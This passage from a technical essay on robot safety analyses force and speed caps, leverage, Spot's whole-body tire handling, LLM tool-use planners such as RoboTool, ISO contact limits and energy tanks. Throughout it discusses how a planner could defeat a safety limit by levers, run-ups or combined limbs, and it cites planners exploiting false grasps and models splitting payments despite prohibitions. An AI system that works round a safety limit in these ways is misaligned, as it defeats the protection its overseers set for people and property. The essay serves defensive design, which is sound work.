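The effect is strong even when the arm is only nearly straight. Take two one-metre links with an elbow motor that applies a torque τ. If the elbow is bent by an angle θ away from straight, the arm pushes outwards with a force of

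F = τ / sin(θ/2).

A motor torque of 50 newton-metres produces a push of 100 newtons when the elbow is bent by 60 degrees and 574 newtons when it is bent by 10 degrees. A cap on joint torque would not register this slow push, because the torque is the same in both postures, but a wrist sensor would. A lever made from a found object can multiply force in a similar way outside the arm.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists further ways a robot that looks soft and yielding can produce a harmful load. They include energy stored in springs, gravity, a small or sharp contact area, and a control loop that reacts too aggressively, none of which requires an unusually strong motor.

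### Spot and the tire

The simulated arm needed thousands of practice lifts. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, can search for a motion while carrying one out. In October 2025, the RAI Institute's *From Walking to Working* showed Spot stacking 15-kilogram tires. Boston Dynamics' data sheet, *Spot Arm*, rates Spot's arm at up to 11 kilograms for a peak lift and 5 kilograms for a continuous one.

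In *Sumo* (Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained beforehand keeps Spot balanced and turns broad commands, such as a walking speed or a set of arm angles, into joint commands 50 times a second. A sampling controller chooses which broad commands to send to that policy. It makes random changes to its previous plan to produce a set of 32 plans. It then simulates 1.5 seconds of motion for each plan, using a physics model of the robot and the tire, and scores the results with a cost function. It uses the three best to update its plan, and Spot carries out the beginning of the result. This cycle repeats 20 times a second.

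At that rate the controller tries 640 simulated futures per second. Standing the tire upright took 9.2 seconds on average, so one physical attempt draws on nearly 6,000 simulated futures, but an attempt counter on the real robot would record only one try. A limit on attempts can still protect a drawer's screws, since simulated pulls don't loosen them, but it does almost nothing to limit how widely the robot searches.

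According to the RAI Institute, the controller has "no prescribed manipulation mode". Spot may use its arm, front legs, body or a mixture of them, and it can stand on three legs while it raises the tire with its other limbs. Nobody programmed the sequence of contacts, but the cost function Zhang and colleagues used for this task rewards Spot for bringing its gripper, a front foot and its torso to chosen positions around the tire. The engineers therefore encouraged the use of the whole body, and the search determined when and how to use each part.

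Spot stood the tire upright in all ten trials that Zhang and colleagues report, and stacked one tire on another in eight of ten, taking 16.5 seconds on average. The RAI Institute reports faster times for standing the tire up, averaging 5.9 seconds with a best of 3.7. Both versions relied on external cameras to track the robot and the tire, and on a separate computer for planning.

Comparing the tire's 15 kilograms with the arm's 11 slightly overstates the feat. When a robot tips up a tire that is lying flat, the ground carries part of the weight. If the tire is evenly weighted, lifting one edge takes an upward pull of only half its weight, about 74 newtons, or enough to hold 7.5 kilograms. That is above the arm's continuous rating but below its peak rating, so a slow lift with the arm alone might have been possible with a good enough grip. The RAI Institute says Spot's performance depended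 on fast, dynamic movement, and the short times support this.

Another detail in *Sumo* is closer to specification gaming. Some tasks, such as dragging a crowd barrier, require Spot to grip an object. The controller detects a grip when something prevents the gripper from closing, and rewards a firm one. Because the planner could otherwise exploit false grasps in its simulations, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for closing the gripper on empty air, ten times as large as the maximum reward. They had to anticipate this loophole in their cost function, and a designer who writes a force limit for the same planner would also have to anticipate loopholes in that limit.

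The sampling controller isn't a language model, but it would be easy to combine with one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future foundation models could supply the goals, object models or cost functions for Sumo to use. A language model would then only have to specify an open drawer as the goal, and the search would find a way to open it. The language model's poor grasp of physics would therefore offer much less protection.

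### Capability ratings and safety limits

Exceeding a robot arm's payload rating isn't necessarily dangerous. Pasricha, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Compliant Trajectory Diffusion for Super-Nominal Payload Manipulation*, point out that manufacturers usually derive these ratings from the arm's worst posture and apply them to every posture. Their planner kept a Franka Panda arm, rated at 3 kilograms, within its joint torque and speed limits while it carried loads of 5.4 and 6.8 kilograms. They calculate that 67.6% of the arm's workspace remains usable at three times the rated load.

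Some of the spare capacity depends on how long the motors are overloaded. Stepura and Dayan simulated a Mitsubishi arm rated for 1.6 kilograms and found that it could lift 10 kilograms along a minimal-energy path. Overloading the motors for up to a second at a time raised this to 15 kilograms. Mitsubishi hadn't published how much overload the motors could take, so they assumed the one-second allowance and an equal period for cooling. Pasricha and colleagues warn that joints run hotter under heavy loads and that nobody has yet tested the long-term wear.

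A payload rating is a conservative figure for what a robot can reliably do, so it can be too low to serve as a safety limit, which has to cover everything the robot could do. The 11 kilograms on Spot's data sheet is a reliable minimum rather than a maximum, so it doesn't rule out Spot tipping over a 15-kilogram object. The same data sheet gives the tip of the arm a top speed of 10 metres per second, which matters more for a collision than either lifting figure.

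### Caps on speed and moving mass

The most direct way to limit a blow is to cap speed before contact. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the highest speed that keeps the peak force below F_max is

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ),  where 1/μ = 1/m_moving + 1/m_struck.

Here m_moving is the mass in motion, m_struck is the mass of whatever it hits, and μ combines the two. A drawer catch attached to a heavy cabinet hardly moves, so μ is just the moving mass. A stiffness of 200,000 newtons per metre roughly matches the 5-millisecond stop in the example. To keep the peak force at 50 newtons, the 2-kilogram drawer must move no faster than about 8 centimetres per second. If pans bring the drawer's mass to 10 kilograms, the limit drops to 3.5 centimetres per second.

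A robot capped at 8 centimetres per second can still open a 40-centimetre drawer in five seconds, so the cap barely hinders work in the kitchen. It would rule out Spot's fast handling of the tire, which is a good reason to apply strict speed caps only where a fragile object or vulnerable person is within reach.

The moving mass includes the arm as well as the load, and the arm's contribution changes with its posture. Reflected mass is the arm's effective mass when it hits something in a particular direction. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, recommends postures with a low reflected mass in the directions where contact is likely, since they allow higher safe speeds. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes a controller that calculates the reflected mass for the arm's current posture and looks up a safe speed on a curve based on injury data. It also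 calculates a speed that should avoid startling a person nearby. Close to a person, the arm moves at the lowest of these two speeds and the speed its task calls for.

Speed usually needs a stricter cap than mass. In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) found that speed matters most in blunt blows to a head that is free to move, and that extra robot mass makes little difference beyond a certain point. This is because μ in the formula is close to the mass of the head whenever the robot is much heavier than the head. This doesn't hold for someone pinned against a wall, or for a drawer catch.

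A speed cap also makes the joint torque limit more useful. When the arm moves slowly, the controller can calculate the force at its tip from the torques and the posture, and stop before that force gets too high. The calculation becomes unreliable as the arm nears full extension, so the designer should either keep the elbow bent during contact or measure the force directly. Neither precaution limits the energy stored in a spring. For that, the designer would need an energy budget, which caps the total work the robot may do on its surroundings.

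### Limits that cover the whole body

Spot's gripper can squeeze with at most 130 newtons, according to Boston Dynamics. But the robot and its arm together have a mass of 39.7 kilograms, so it could press down on an object with up to 389 newtons by leaning on it. A cap at the gripper doesn't limit this, or a push from a leg or the torso. Splitting can also happen in space. If each limb has its own cap, two limbs pushing the same drawer can apply twice the permitted force.

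The designer should therefore add up the forces that all parts of the robot exert on the same object, taking direction into account, because two arms that pull the same way reinforce each other. But two arms that squeeze a box from opposite sides with 50 newtons each exert a net force of zero and may still crush it, so each contact also needs its own limit. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* defines such a limit as a margin between the permitted and the actual contact force, which must stay positive at every moment. It adds that any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the contact and injury models.

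Controllers can already enforce force constraints while coordinating a robot's whole body. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a test on a real humanoid that balanced on one leg while moving its hand. The controller chose torques for the whole body and kept the forces at the feet within the range needed for balance. A safety filter also enforced a workspace boundary, because out-of-reach targets can drive the robot towards fully stretched postures and cause excessive joint speeds. These constraints protected the robot's balance, so protecting a drawer the same way would require sensors or reliable force estimates at every surface that might touch the drawer.

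A force or speed cap should also act on the commands after the planner has chosen them. In *Sumo*, the penalty for a fall is only a term in the planner's cost function. It depends on the simulator predicting the fall within the next 1.5 seconds, and a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh it. *Sumo* already trims each command to the range that the balancing policy accepts, but trimming commands separately doesn't limit their combined effect. If Spot walks forward at half a metre per second while its arm swings forward at the same speed relative to its body, the gripper moves at one metre per second. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined speed of whichever part is about to make contact.

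## A language model that built a lever

A force cap that covers a robot's whole body still limits only the force at the robot, which a lever can then multiply. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a language model could plan the use of a lever. Its system, RoboTool, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan tasks beyond the robot's own reach or strength.

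### Four components and six tasks

RoboTool starts from a text that describes the task, the objects with their positions and sizes, and the robot's limits. Four components, each a copy of GPT-4 with its own prompt, work in sequence. The Analyzer looks for the factors that determine whether the task is possible. When a robot dog had to walk from one sofa to another, for example, the Analyzer calculated that the gap was 40 centimetres and noted that the dog could cross only 10. The Planner considers possible uses for each object and writes the steps, which in the sofa task included pushing a surfboard across the gap. The Calculator works out the coordinates, and the Coder turns the plan into a program that calls the robot's ready-made skills.

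Xu and colleagues ran every task ten times with each version of the system:

| Task | Solution | Simulation | Simulation, no Analyzer | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches a distant milk carton | Hammer as a hook | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Arm grasps a distant can | Stick pushes the can onto a paper strip, arm pulls the strip | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Arm presses a distant button | Magnetic blocks joined into a stick | 80% | 20% | 80% |
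| Dog crosses between sofas | Surfboard as a bridge | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Dog climbs a high sofa | Boxes as steps | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Dog lifts a heavy cube | Surfboard as a lever | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Average | | 87% | 42% | 77% |

Without the Calculator, the average in simulation fell to 25%. A version that wrote code straight from the description scored 7%. The simulated results for the dog are weaker evidence than those for the arm, because they rest on people's judgement of the generated code. The hardware result for the lever, nine successes in ten, is more convincing.

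### The cube and the surfboard

The dog could look up an object's position and size, walk, climb and push. It had no skill for lifting, and the cube was too heavy for it to push. The Analyzer identified this weight limit in all ten simulated runs. A surfboard lay over a yoga roller, with a chair holding up one end. The dog pushed the chair away, which left the board free to tip, and walked onto the end of the board. Its weight pushed that end down and raised the cube at the other.

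The experimenters had laid out most of the lever and the dog only removed a prop, so "built" overstates what happened. But the model had to recognise that a surfboard and a yoga roller could work as a lever, and that the dog could supply the force by standing on it.

Removing the Analyzer cut success on this task from 80% to 20%. Most plans from the weaker versions still pushed the chair away, but they tended to ignore the cube's weight and assume that the falling board alone would lift it. GPT-4 could find the lever without the Analyzer, but often failed to use it properly. The other weaker versions succeeded in 30% or 40% of runs, and with only ten runs each, chance could explain the differences among them.

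The Analyzer also affected whether RoboTool used a tool. When the gap was narrow or the sofa low, the full system usually managed without one, while the version without an Analyzer tended to use tools anyway. The full system used tools mostly when the task exceeded one of the robot's stated limits. If a designer entered a low safety cap as the robot's strength, the planner would probably use levers more often.

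### The lever law

A lever turns about a pivot. If friction is negligible, the force at the load is

F_out = F_in × a / b,

where a is the distance from the pivot to the robot's hand and b is the distance from the pivot to the load. Suppose the household robot pushes with 50 newtons on the long arm of a 5-to-1 lever and moves it 10 centimetres. The short arm pushes on the drawer with 250 newtons and moves 2 centimetres. The work is the same on both sides:

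50 × 0.10 = 250 × 0.02 = 5 joules.

A sensor at the wrist reads 50 newtons throughout, so the robot never exceeds a 50-newton cap there. A speed cap doesn't help either, because the lever multiplies force even when the robot pushes slowly.

A robot that stands on the lever bypasses a cap on pushing or pulling, because its weight supplies the force. A 12-kilogram robot on the long end of the same lever could balance a 60-kilogram load while its motors did little more than hold it upright.

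To keep the force on the drawer below 50 newtons, the designer would have to lower the wrist cap to 10 newtons whenever the robot used this lever. But how much the lever multiplies force depends on where the pivot is. If the robot holds one end of a 30-centimetre bar and the pivot is 5 centimetres from the other end, the lever multiplies the force by 25/5, or five. If the pivot slips to 3 centimetres from the end, it multiplies the force by nine, so 10 newtons at the wrist becomes 90 at the drawer. The cap therefore has to apply to the force at the drawer, which the robot must measure directly or estimate from the positions of its hand, the pivot and the load. A sharp tip would also concentrate that force on a smaller area.

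### Models that design their own tools

RoboTool used objects already in the scene and depended on a detailed description of them. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues note in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) that it also needed an explicit statement of the task's constraints. Newer systems design their own tools or work out how to use unfamiliar ones.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built RobotSmith, a system in which one copy of OpenAI's o3-mini proposed a tool and another criticised it until the design looked sound. A model then drafted the arm's movements, and an optimiser adjusted the tool and movements together in 50 rounds of 20 simulated trials. On nine tasks, such as flattening dough and filling a bottle, RobotSmith succeeded in 50.0% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the arm without a tool, 11.1% with a tool from an online catalogue and 21.4% with one from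 a text-to-3D program. RobotSmith's rate fell to 5% when the researchers stopped optimising the movements, so the model's first plan was rarely good enough by itself. They also 3D-printed tools for two of the tasks, and a real arm used them successfully.

In *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model designs a tool together with the movements for using it, then improves both over several generations. Across 12 tasks, the system outperformed tools that people had described to the model, by a normalised average of 64.7%. It also outperformed ordinary human tools by 24.3% on the four tasks that included this comparison. All tests were in simulation.

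A search can also produce levers without a language model. In *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) specified physical results, such as a bolt turned to a certain angle, and searched among up to 56 million ways of joining simple blocks to a handle. One of the resulting tools hammers in a nail and pries out another. The 3D-printed tools completed all four test tasks on a real robot. The search also penalised large control signals, which favours tools that turn a small effort into a large effect, as a force cap at the wrist would.

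In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how a robot can use unfamiliar tools. Their agent rebuilds the scene in simulation, identifies which part of a tool performs the task, and tests its answer before moving the real arm. Movements adapted to new tools in this way succeeded in 86.1% of simulated trials. On three real tasks, including hooking a keyring and cutting sand, the system's success rate was 30.7 percentage points higher than that of the control model it builds on.

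Improvising with whatever is on the table remains harder. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated puzzles and altered versions of them, which might remove an object that the usual solution needs or add a decoy, such as a soft board that looks like a rigid lever. Without any training on the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 35.0% of trials on ten originals and 27.7% on their altered versions. The best policy trained on human demonstrations reached 13.4% and 9.3%. A planner built on the much older GPT-4o reached 60.8% and 44.4% when the simulator gave it exact object positions and carried out every movement perfectly, which suggests that execution is a large part of the difficulty. The altered puzzles test whether a robot can find another way when its first plan no longer works, which is the same skill it would need to get round a safety limit.

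### A fact about strength or a rule about force

Xu and colleagues chose tasks that were impossible without tools, presented the robot's limitations as obstacles, and wanted the model to overcome them, so RoboTool's lever was not specification gaming. The dog's weakness wasn't a safeguard, and lifting the cube was the goal. But a safety limit can be described to a planner in much the same words as a physical limitation.

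Suppose the household robot's instructions say that the arm can pull with at most 50 newtons. If this describes the strength of its motors, it helps define P, and using a lever is a sensible way to open a stuck drawer. If it is a rule to protect the drawer, it is meant to limit H, and using a lever defeats its purpose. The planner can't distinguish these cases from the number alone.

RoboTool's formal description of a task includes constraints from the environment and from the robot's physical limits, but has no separate category for what the robot is allowed to do. In the can task, one environmental constraint is "the scroll cannot be lifted". The arm drags the scroll, a strip of paper, across the table with the can on top. This is fine if the paper is merely awkward to pick up, but if the constraint is there because the paper is fragile, dragging may tear it.

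The same ambiguity appears in a safety test in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models. The test's safety instruction requires two arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms and then reads, "I cannot lift objects over 20kg." That sentence could forbid the robot to raise a 25-kilogram suitcase by any means, or it could just describe the strength of its arms. The model only has to point to objects that meet the constraints, so the test doesn't reveal whether it would use a lever.

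Models have trouble even with this simpler task. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all had violation rates of at least 30% on constraints of this kind. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

Simulation can't resolve the ambiguity. Akbulut and colleagues' system uses simulated trials to find tools that suit both the task and the robot's physical limits, such as its payload. But people decide what load is permitted, so the planner can account for that limit only if someone specifies it.

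*SafeMind* (2025), a study of safety in robots controlled by language models, uses a planner prompt with a separate field for safety constraints. This is a good start, but the prompt only tells the planner to "consider" the constraints. For the drawer, the field could state that no part of the drawer may carry more than 50 newtons, whatever applies the force, and that the limit is there to keep the front attached. The arm's maximum pull belongs in a different field. Error messages should make the same distinction, because a planner that receives only "force limit reached" may conclude that the arm is too weak and look for a way to apply more force.

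Clear wording prevents misunderstandings but doesn't enforce the rule. The models in the simulated bank sometimes split payments even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. So the drawer still needs a cap on the force that reaches it, or a limit on which tools and contacts the robot may use.

### What a limit on tools would cost

Banning tools would make some robots less useful. On tasks chosen because they need tools, RobotSmith succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for an arm without tools. A ban would affect a robot that mostly carries laundry much less.

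A list of approved tools is less restrictive, but it could still leave the robot unable to do many tasks, since the success rate with catalogue tools was 11.1%. Many of those tools were awkward for a robot to hold, and the catalogue search sometimes picked unsuitable ones, such as a hammer for flattening dough. A list compiled for a particular robot and its usual tasks should work better.

Another weakness of tool lists is that an object's danger depends on how the robot uses it. RoboTool used a hammer harmlessly to hook a milk carton, and it used a surfboard as a bridge in one task and a lever in another. A list also leaves out the robot's own body, which Spot used as a lever to tip up a tire.

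Limiting contacts is more precise. The robot could use any suitable tool on food and loose objects, but only its gripper could touch the drawer or the cabinet around it. To use a tool there, it would have to ask a person first. This would sometimes delay a harmless solution, such as sliding a spatula into the drawer to press down a jammed ladle. The alternative is to set the wrist cap for the worst plausible lever. If that lever multiplied force by nine, the cap would be only 5.6 newtons, barely enough to open a drawer that isn't stuck, so asking is usually the better choice.

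## Contact limits for robots beside people, the tool in the gripper, and energy budgets

Factories where robots work beside people already set limits at the point of contact. Engineers start from the force and pressure that a part of the human body can take, then work out how fast the robot may move. This works well for a blunt, light arm doing a known job, but less well when a planner chooses the robot's tools, because a knife or a heavy pan changes the calculation as soon as the robot grips it.

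### Force and pressure limits for each part of the body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the best-known limits in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body, at roughly the level where pain begins. Much of the data comes from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it hurt. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits leave some margin. But the specification covers industrial robots and the volunteers were adults, so a household robot would probably need lower limits around children.

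The force limits apply to blunt surfaces, and the pressure limits apply to surfaces like the corner of a gripper, which DGUV (2019), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, calls semi-sharp.

The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. A hand clamped against something solid stays under pressure, but it can recoil from an impact that lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates more force for such a short time, so the specification generally allows twice as much as for clamping. It doesn't allow this increase for the skull, forehead and face, and slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, list any impact to the head or neck as forbidden.

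When ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots in 2025, it included these limits unchanged in an annex of ISO 10218-2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that the revised standard also no longer classifies a robot by itself as collaborative. It uses the term only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

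As with the drawer catch, the limit has to apply before the impact, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They use the same formula, v = F / √(μ k), where m_R is now the robot's effective mass, m_H that of the body part and k the stiffness of the tissue. In a collision the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum determines that common speed, and the kinetic energy that the masses have lost by then is

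½ μ v²,  where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The tissue has absorbed this energy. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

What happens after the moment of greatest compression doesn't matter, because the force has already peaked.

The review applies the formula to a Franka Panda arm without a tool. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its whole payload, which comes to 5.545 kilograms for this arm. It gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, more than the forearm's real 1.4, because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils too. That makes μ 1.47 kilograms. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a guide for installers, lists a forearm stiffness of 40, in newtons per millimetre, or 40,000 newtons per metre. With a force limit of 320 newtons for a brief impact, the highest speed is

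v = 320 / √(1.47 × 40,000) ≈ 1.32 metres per second,

which matches the speed the review published. The clamping limit is half that force, but the result depends on which mass goes into the formula:

| Contact with the forearm | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, forearm free to recoil | 320 N | 1.47 kg | 1.32 m/s |
| Clamping, as ISO/TS 15066 calculates it | 160 N | 1.47 kg | 0.66 m/s |
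| Clamping, forearm unable to move | 160 N | 5.545 kg | 0.34 m/s |

A forearm that can't recoil behaves like the drawer catch, so μ equals the robot's effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for clamping but still calculates μ as if the forearm could move. That gives a speed limit of 0.66 metres per second. If the robot hit a forearm trapped against a worktop at that speed, the force would peak at about 311 newtons, nearly twice the limit. The review recommends using the robot's effective mass for μ wherever clamping is possible.

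The payload's full mass counts toward the robot's effective mass, so a 3-kilogram pot in the gripper lowers the clamping speed limit from 0.34 to 0.27 metres per second. The rule for the robot's own mass is an approximation. In some postures the real effective mass is larger than the rule gives, so the calculated speed limit is too high.

Uncertainty about what the robot might hit slows it far more than the pot does. A robot that can't tell a hand from a face has to move as if it might clamp a face, at about 0.10 metres per second. According to the review, one that can recognise a less sensitive body part and rule out clamping may move more than ten times as fast. Most factories use the slow speed, partly because the sensing isn't reliable enough yet.

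### Fifty newtons on a knife point

Force limits assume a blunt contact. Pressure is force divided by area, so the household robot's 50 newtons produce 0.5 megapascals over a fingertip-sized square centimetre and 50 megapascals over one square millimetre, about the size of a worn knife point. The wrist sensor reads 50 newtons in both cases. The review puts the pressure from a foam ball below 0.5 megapascals and from a needle above 10.

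The review also suggests letting a robot move faster when it touches people over a larger area, with twice the speed for twice the area. This can be right only while the pressure limit is tighter than the force limit. Once the surface is broad and blunt, the force limit is the tighter one, and more padding no longer allows more speed by spreading the contact.

Robotics researchers had mostly studied blunt collisions until Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger tested sharp tools in *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (2010). *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) gave a fuller account. The researchers fitted a 14-kilogram arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors or a screwdriver. They took the tools out of their handles and glued them into rigid mounts so that nothing would give on impact. The arm stabbed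 and cut a silicone block and a pig's leg, with collision detection on or off. Detection relied on torque sensors in the joints, while a separate sensor at the wrist only recorded the force.

In one test the arm drove the kitchen knife towards a point 8 centimetres inside the silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed then recommended for robots near people. When the robot did not react to the collision, the blade went in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 newtons. In some of the tests without collision detection, the wounds could have killed a person. RobAid's *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea* recounts that Haddadin was confident enough in the detection to demonstrate it on his own bare arm.

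A rough calculation shows why the low speed was so little help. If the force rose evenly to 220 newtons over 35 millimetres, the knife did

½ × 220 × 0.035 ≈ 3.9 joules

of work. Even if all 14 kilograms of the arm had been moving at the speed of the blade, its kinetic energy would have been only 0.44 joules. The motors supplied the rest by continuing to push after contact. A speed cap covers the energy the arm brings to a collision but not the energy the motors add during it.

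This is also why the detection worked. A blunt impact ends too quickly for any realistic robot to soften it by reacting, although Haddadin and colleagues considered such impacts a very limited risk at up to 2 metres per second if the person can recoil. A stab is far more dangerous but much slower. At 0.25 metres per second, a blade advances a quarter of a millimetre per millisecond, so a controller that detects the contact within ten milliseconds has a chance to stop it near the surface. A sharper blade is harder to detect because it meets less resistance.

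### What the standards require for tools

In 2016 Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife was an acceptable collaborative application, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Under the 2025 standard, the assessment covers the whole application, including the knife, so the robot's force limit alone can't determine the answer. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the revision also added guidance on grippers and other end-of-arm tools that was previously in a separate report.

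This arrangement assumes that whoever assesses the application knows which tool the robot will use. An engineer who installs a robot to screw lids on jars knows this. But a language model that needs to pry a drawer open chooses the tool months after the assessment, and if it picks a bread knife, the result is a different application that nobody has assessed.

The designer can close this gap by tying the limits to what the gripper is holding. With an empty gripper or a wooden spoon, the ordinary force and speed limits apply. With anything sharp, no contact force is acceptable, so the robot has to keep its distance from people, move with the edge covered or ask someone to take over. The robot should treat any object it can't identify as sharp. This rule requires reliable tool recognition, and it would slow the robot whenever it carried something unfamiliar.

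ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, which covers machinery in general, also sorts contacts into five groups, including sliding ones, and caps the energy of the mildest impacts at 0.18 joules per square centimetre. Energy per area is a better proxy for injury than force alone. But the smallest contact area the draft evaluates is 0.8 square centimetres, eighty times the area of the knife point in the example, so its limits don't cover knives either.

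### Why energy is a better quantity to cap

The formula for speed rests on energy. A forearm under 160 newtons stores 160² / (2 × 40,000) = 0.32 joules, and that is the most a robot may deliver to it in clamping. Rearranged, the relation gives the highest force that an amount of energy E can produce in something of stiffness k:

F = √(2 k E).

An energy budget covers two routes that defeat a force cap at the wrist, levers and run-ups. A lever multiplies force but not work, so 0.32 joules of push compresses the forearm no further than a force of 160 newtons would. A run-up stores the motors' work as kinetic energy, so a budget that counts this work also limits the energy of the impact. An energy budget is the main repair that researchers have proposed, and in principle it suits a planner that invents its own methods, because the designer doesn't have to foresee each way the robot might deliver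 the energy.

In *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction* (2021), Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues proposed such budgets for robots in physical contact with people. Energy is practical to limit because it is coordinate invariant, meaning it has the same value whether an engineer describes the arm by its joint angles or by the position of its hand. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) draws on their work for robots that help people take products apart.

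### How an energy tank works

Controllers usually enforce an energy budget with an energy tank, a number in their software that represents a supply of energy. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) explain and criticise this method in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*.

The designer first fills the tank with an amount T. In every cycle, the controller multiplies the torque τ of each motor by the speed ω at which its joint is turning. The sum is the power P that the motors are delivering, and over a cycle of length Δt it changes the tank to

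T_new = T − P × Δt,  where P = τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + …

If something pushes the arm backwards against its motors, P is negative and the tank fills up. The controller then multiplies the planned command by a factor α:

α = 1 if T is at least ε, or if T is rising; otherwise α = 0.

Here ε is a small energy reserve. When the tank's level is below ε and still falling, the command no longer reaches the motors. The robot must wait until a supervisor, a separate part of the software, refills the tank.

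Pulling a working kitchen drawer with 5 newtons at 8 centimetres per second takes 0.4 watts. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second subtracts 0.0004 joules from the tank per cycle, and opening the drawer by 40 centimetres uses 2 joules. Cutting the command could also make the arm drop whatever it is holding. The controller needs a brake or a separate torque to support the load, and the designer has to decide whether that torque counts towards the tank.

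Energy tanks were invented to solve a different problem: a robot that presses against an unknown object can start to shake or push harder and harder, because the controller and the object form a feedback loop. Engineers prevent this by making the robot passive, which roughly means that it can't generate unlimited energy on its own. A tank makes any controller passive because the controller can use only the energy in the tank.

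Califano and colleagues warn that many people confuse passivity with safety. A robot with 1,000 joules in its energy tank is passive because that amount is finite, but it could release all of it in an instant. The tank doesn't restrain the robot until it is nearly empty. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) even calls a tank in that state a trick for proving passivity. Califano and colleagues also find some uses circular: an engineer adds a safety rule that breaks passivity, then adds a tank to restore it, although the robot was already safe without the tank. They still see a use for tanks, preferably to observe energy and power, and say that designers still have to work out the right amount of energy case by case.

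### Choosing the size of the budget

The kitchen drawer shows how hard that is. The catch in the earlier example has a stiffness of 200,000 newtons per metre, so 50 newtons corresponds to only about 6 millijoules. Opening the drawer takes 2 joules, over 300 times as much, because the robot has to overcome friction. If the designer puts 2 joules in the tank and the drawer jams at the start, all of that energy can go into the catch, and the formula then allows a force of nearly 900 newtons.

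One solution is to keep only a few millijoules in the energy tank and top it up as the drawer moves. If the drawer stops, the top-ups stop too, and the robot can put no more than the remaining energy into the catch, with or without a lever. The few millijoules must also cover the drawer's kinetic energy, which is already 2.5 millijoules for a 2-kilogram drawer moving at 5 centimetres per second. A camera or other sensor should confirm that the drawer itself is moving, because the motion of the robot's hand is weak evidence of this when the hand acts through a lever.

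Friction in the arm's joints may use up more than a few millijoules, and the moving arm also carries energy. Energy budgets are therefore better suited to protecting people than to protecting stiff, fragile furniture. The forearm's allowance of 0.32 joules is about fifty times the catch's because flesh is softer. A force sensor close to the contact would protect the catch better.

A robot with an energy budget still needs a force cap, because a force that moves nothing does no work. A robot that has pinned someone's hand against the worktop can keep pressing without using any more of its budget. The force cap limits how hard it presses, and a time limit on contact makes it let go.

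Power matters as well, because two joules spread over five seconds gently open a drawer, but delivered in a hundredth of a second they are a blow of 200 watts. Some tanks therefore have a valve that limits how fast energy may leave. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) limits both the energy in the tank and the rate at which it leaves, during and after learning. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes another recent design that can strictly limit either the energy or the power at a given moment, but not both.

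### Energy the tank doesn't count

A tank covers only the contributions its designer has connected to it. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) gives a predictive controller a tank for the force that moves the robot's hand in a straight line. The paper states that the tank doesn't count the torques that turn the hand, the commands that the controller calculates in advance, or motions of the arm that leave the hand where it is. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of removing one known source of instability, but it would leave a large gap in a safety budget. Twisting a handle through a quarter turn at 5 newton-metres takes 7.9 joules, and the tank would count none of it. A safety budget should add up the power of every motor, whatever the reason for the command.

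Even a complete count of the work a robot's motors do leaves out other energy in the room. A 5-kilogram pot on a shelf 1.5 metres up has about 74 joules of potential energy. If the shelf has ordinary friction, pushing the pot 10 centimetres to the edge takes about 1.5 joules, so the pot hits the floor, or someone's foot, with about fifty times the energy the robot used to push it. A robot can also release the energy in a spring or use its own weight. A 12-kilogram robot that steps down 10 centimetres onto the end of a lever delivers nearly 12 joules, though its motors do almost no work. Pressing the button of a food mixer takes only a few thousandths of a joule, and the mixer then draws hundreds of watts from the wall.

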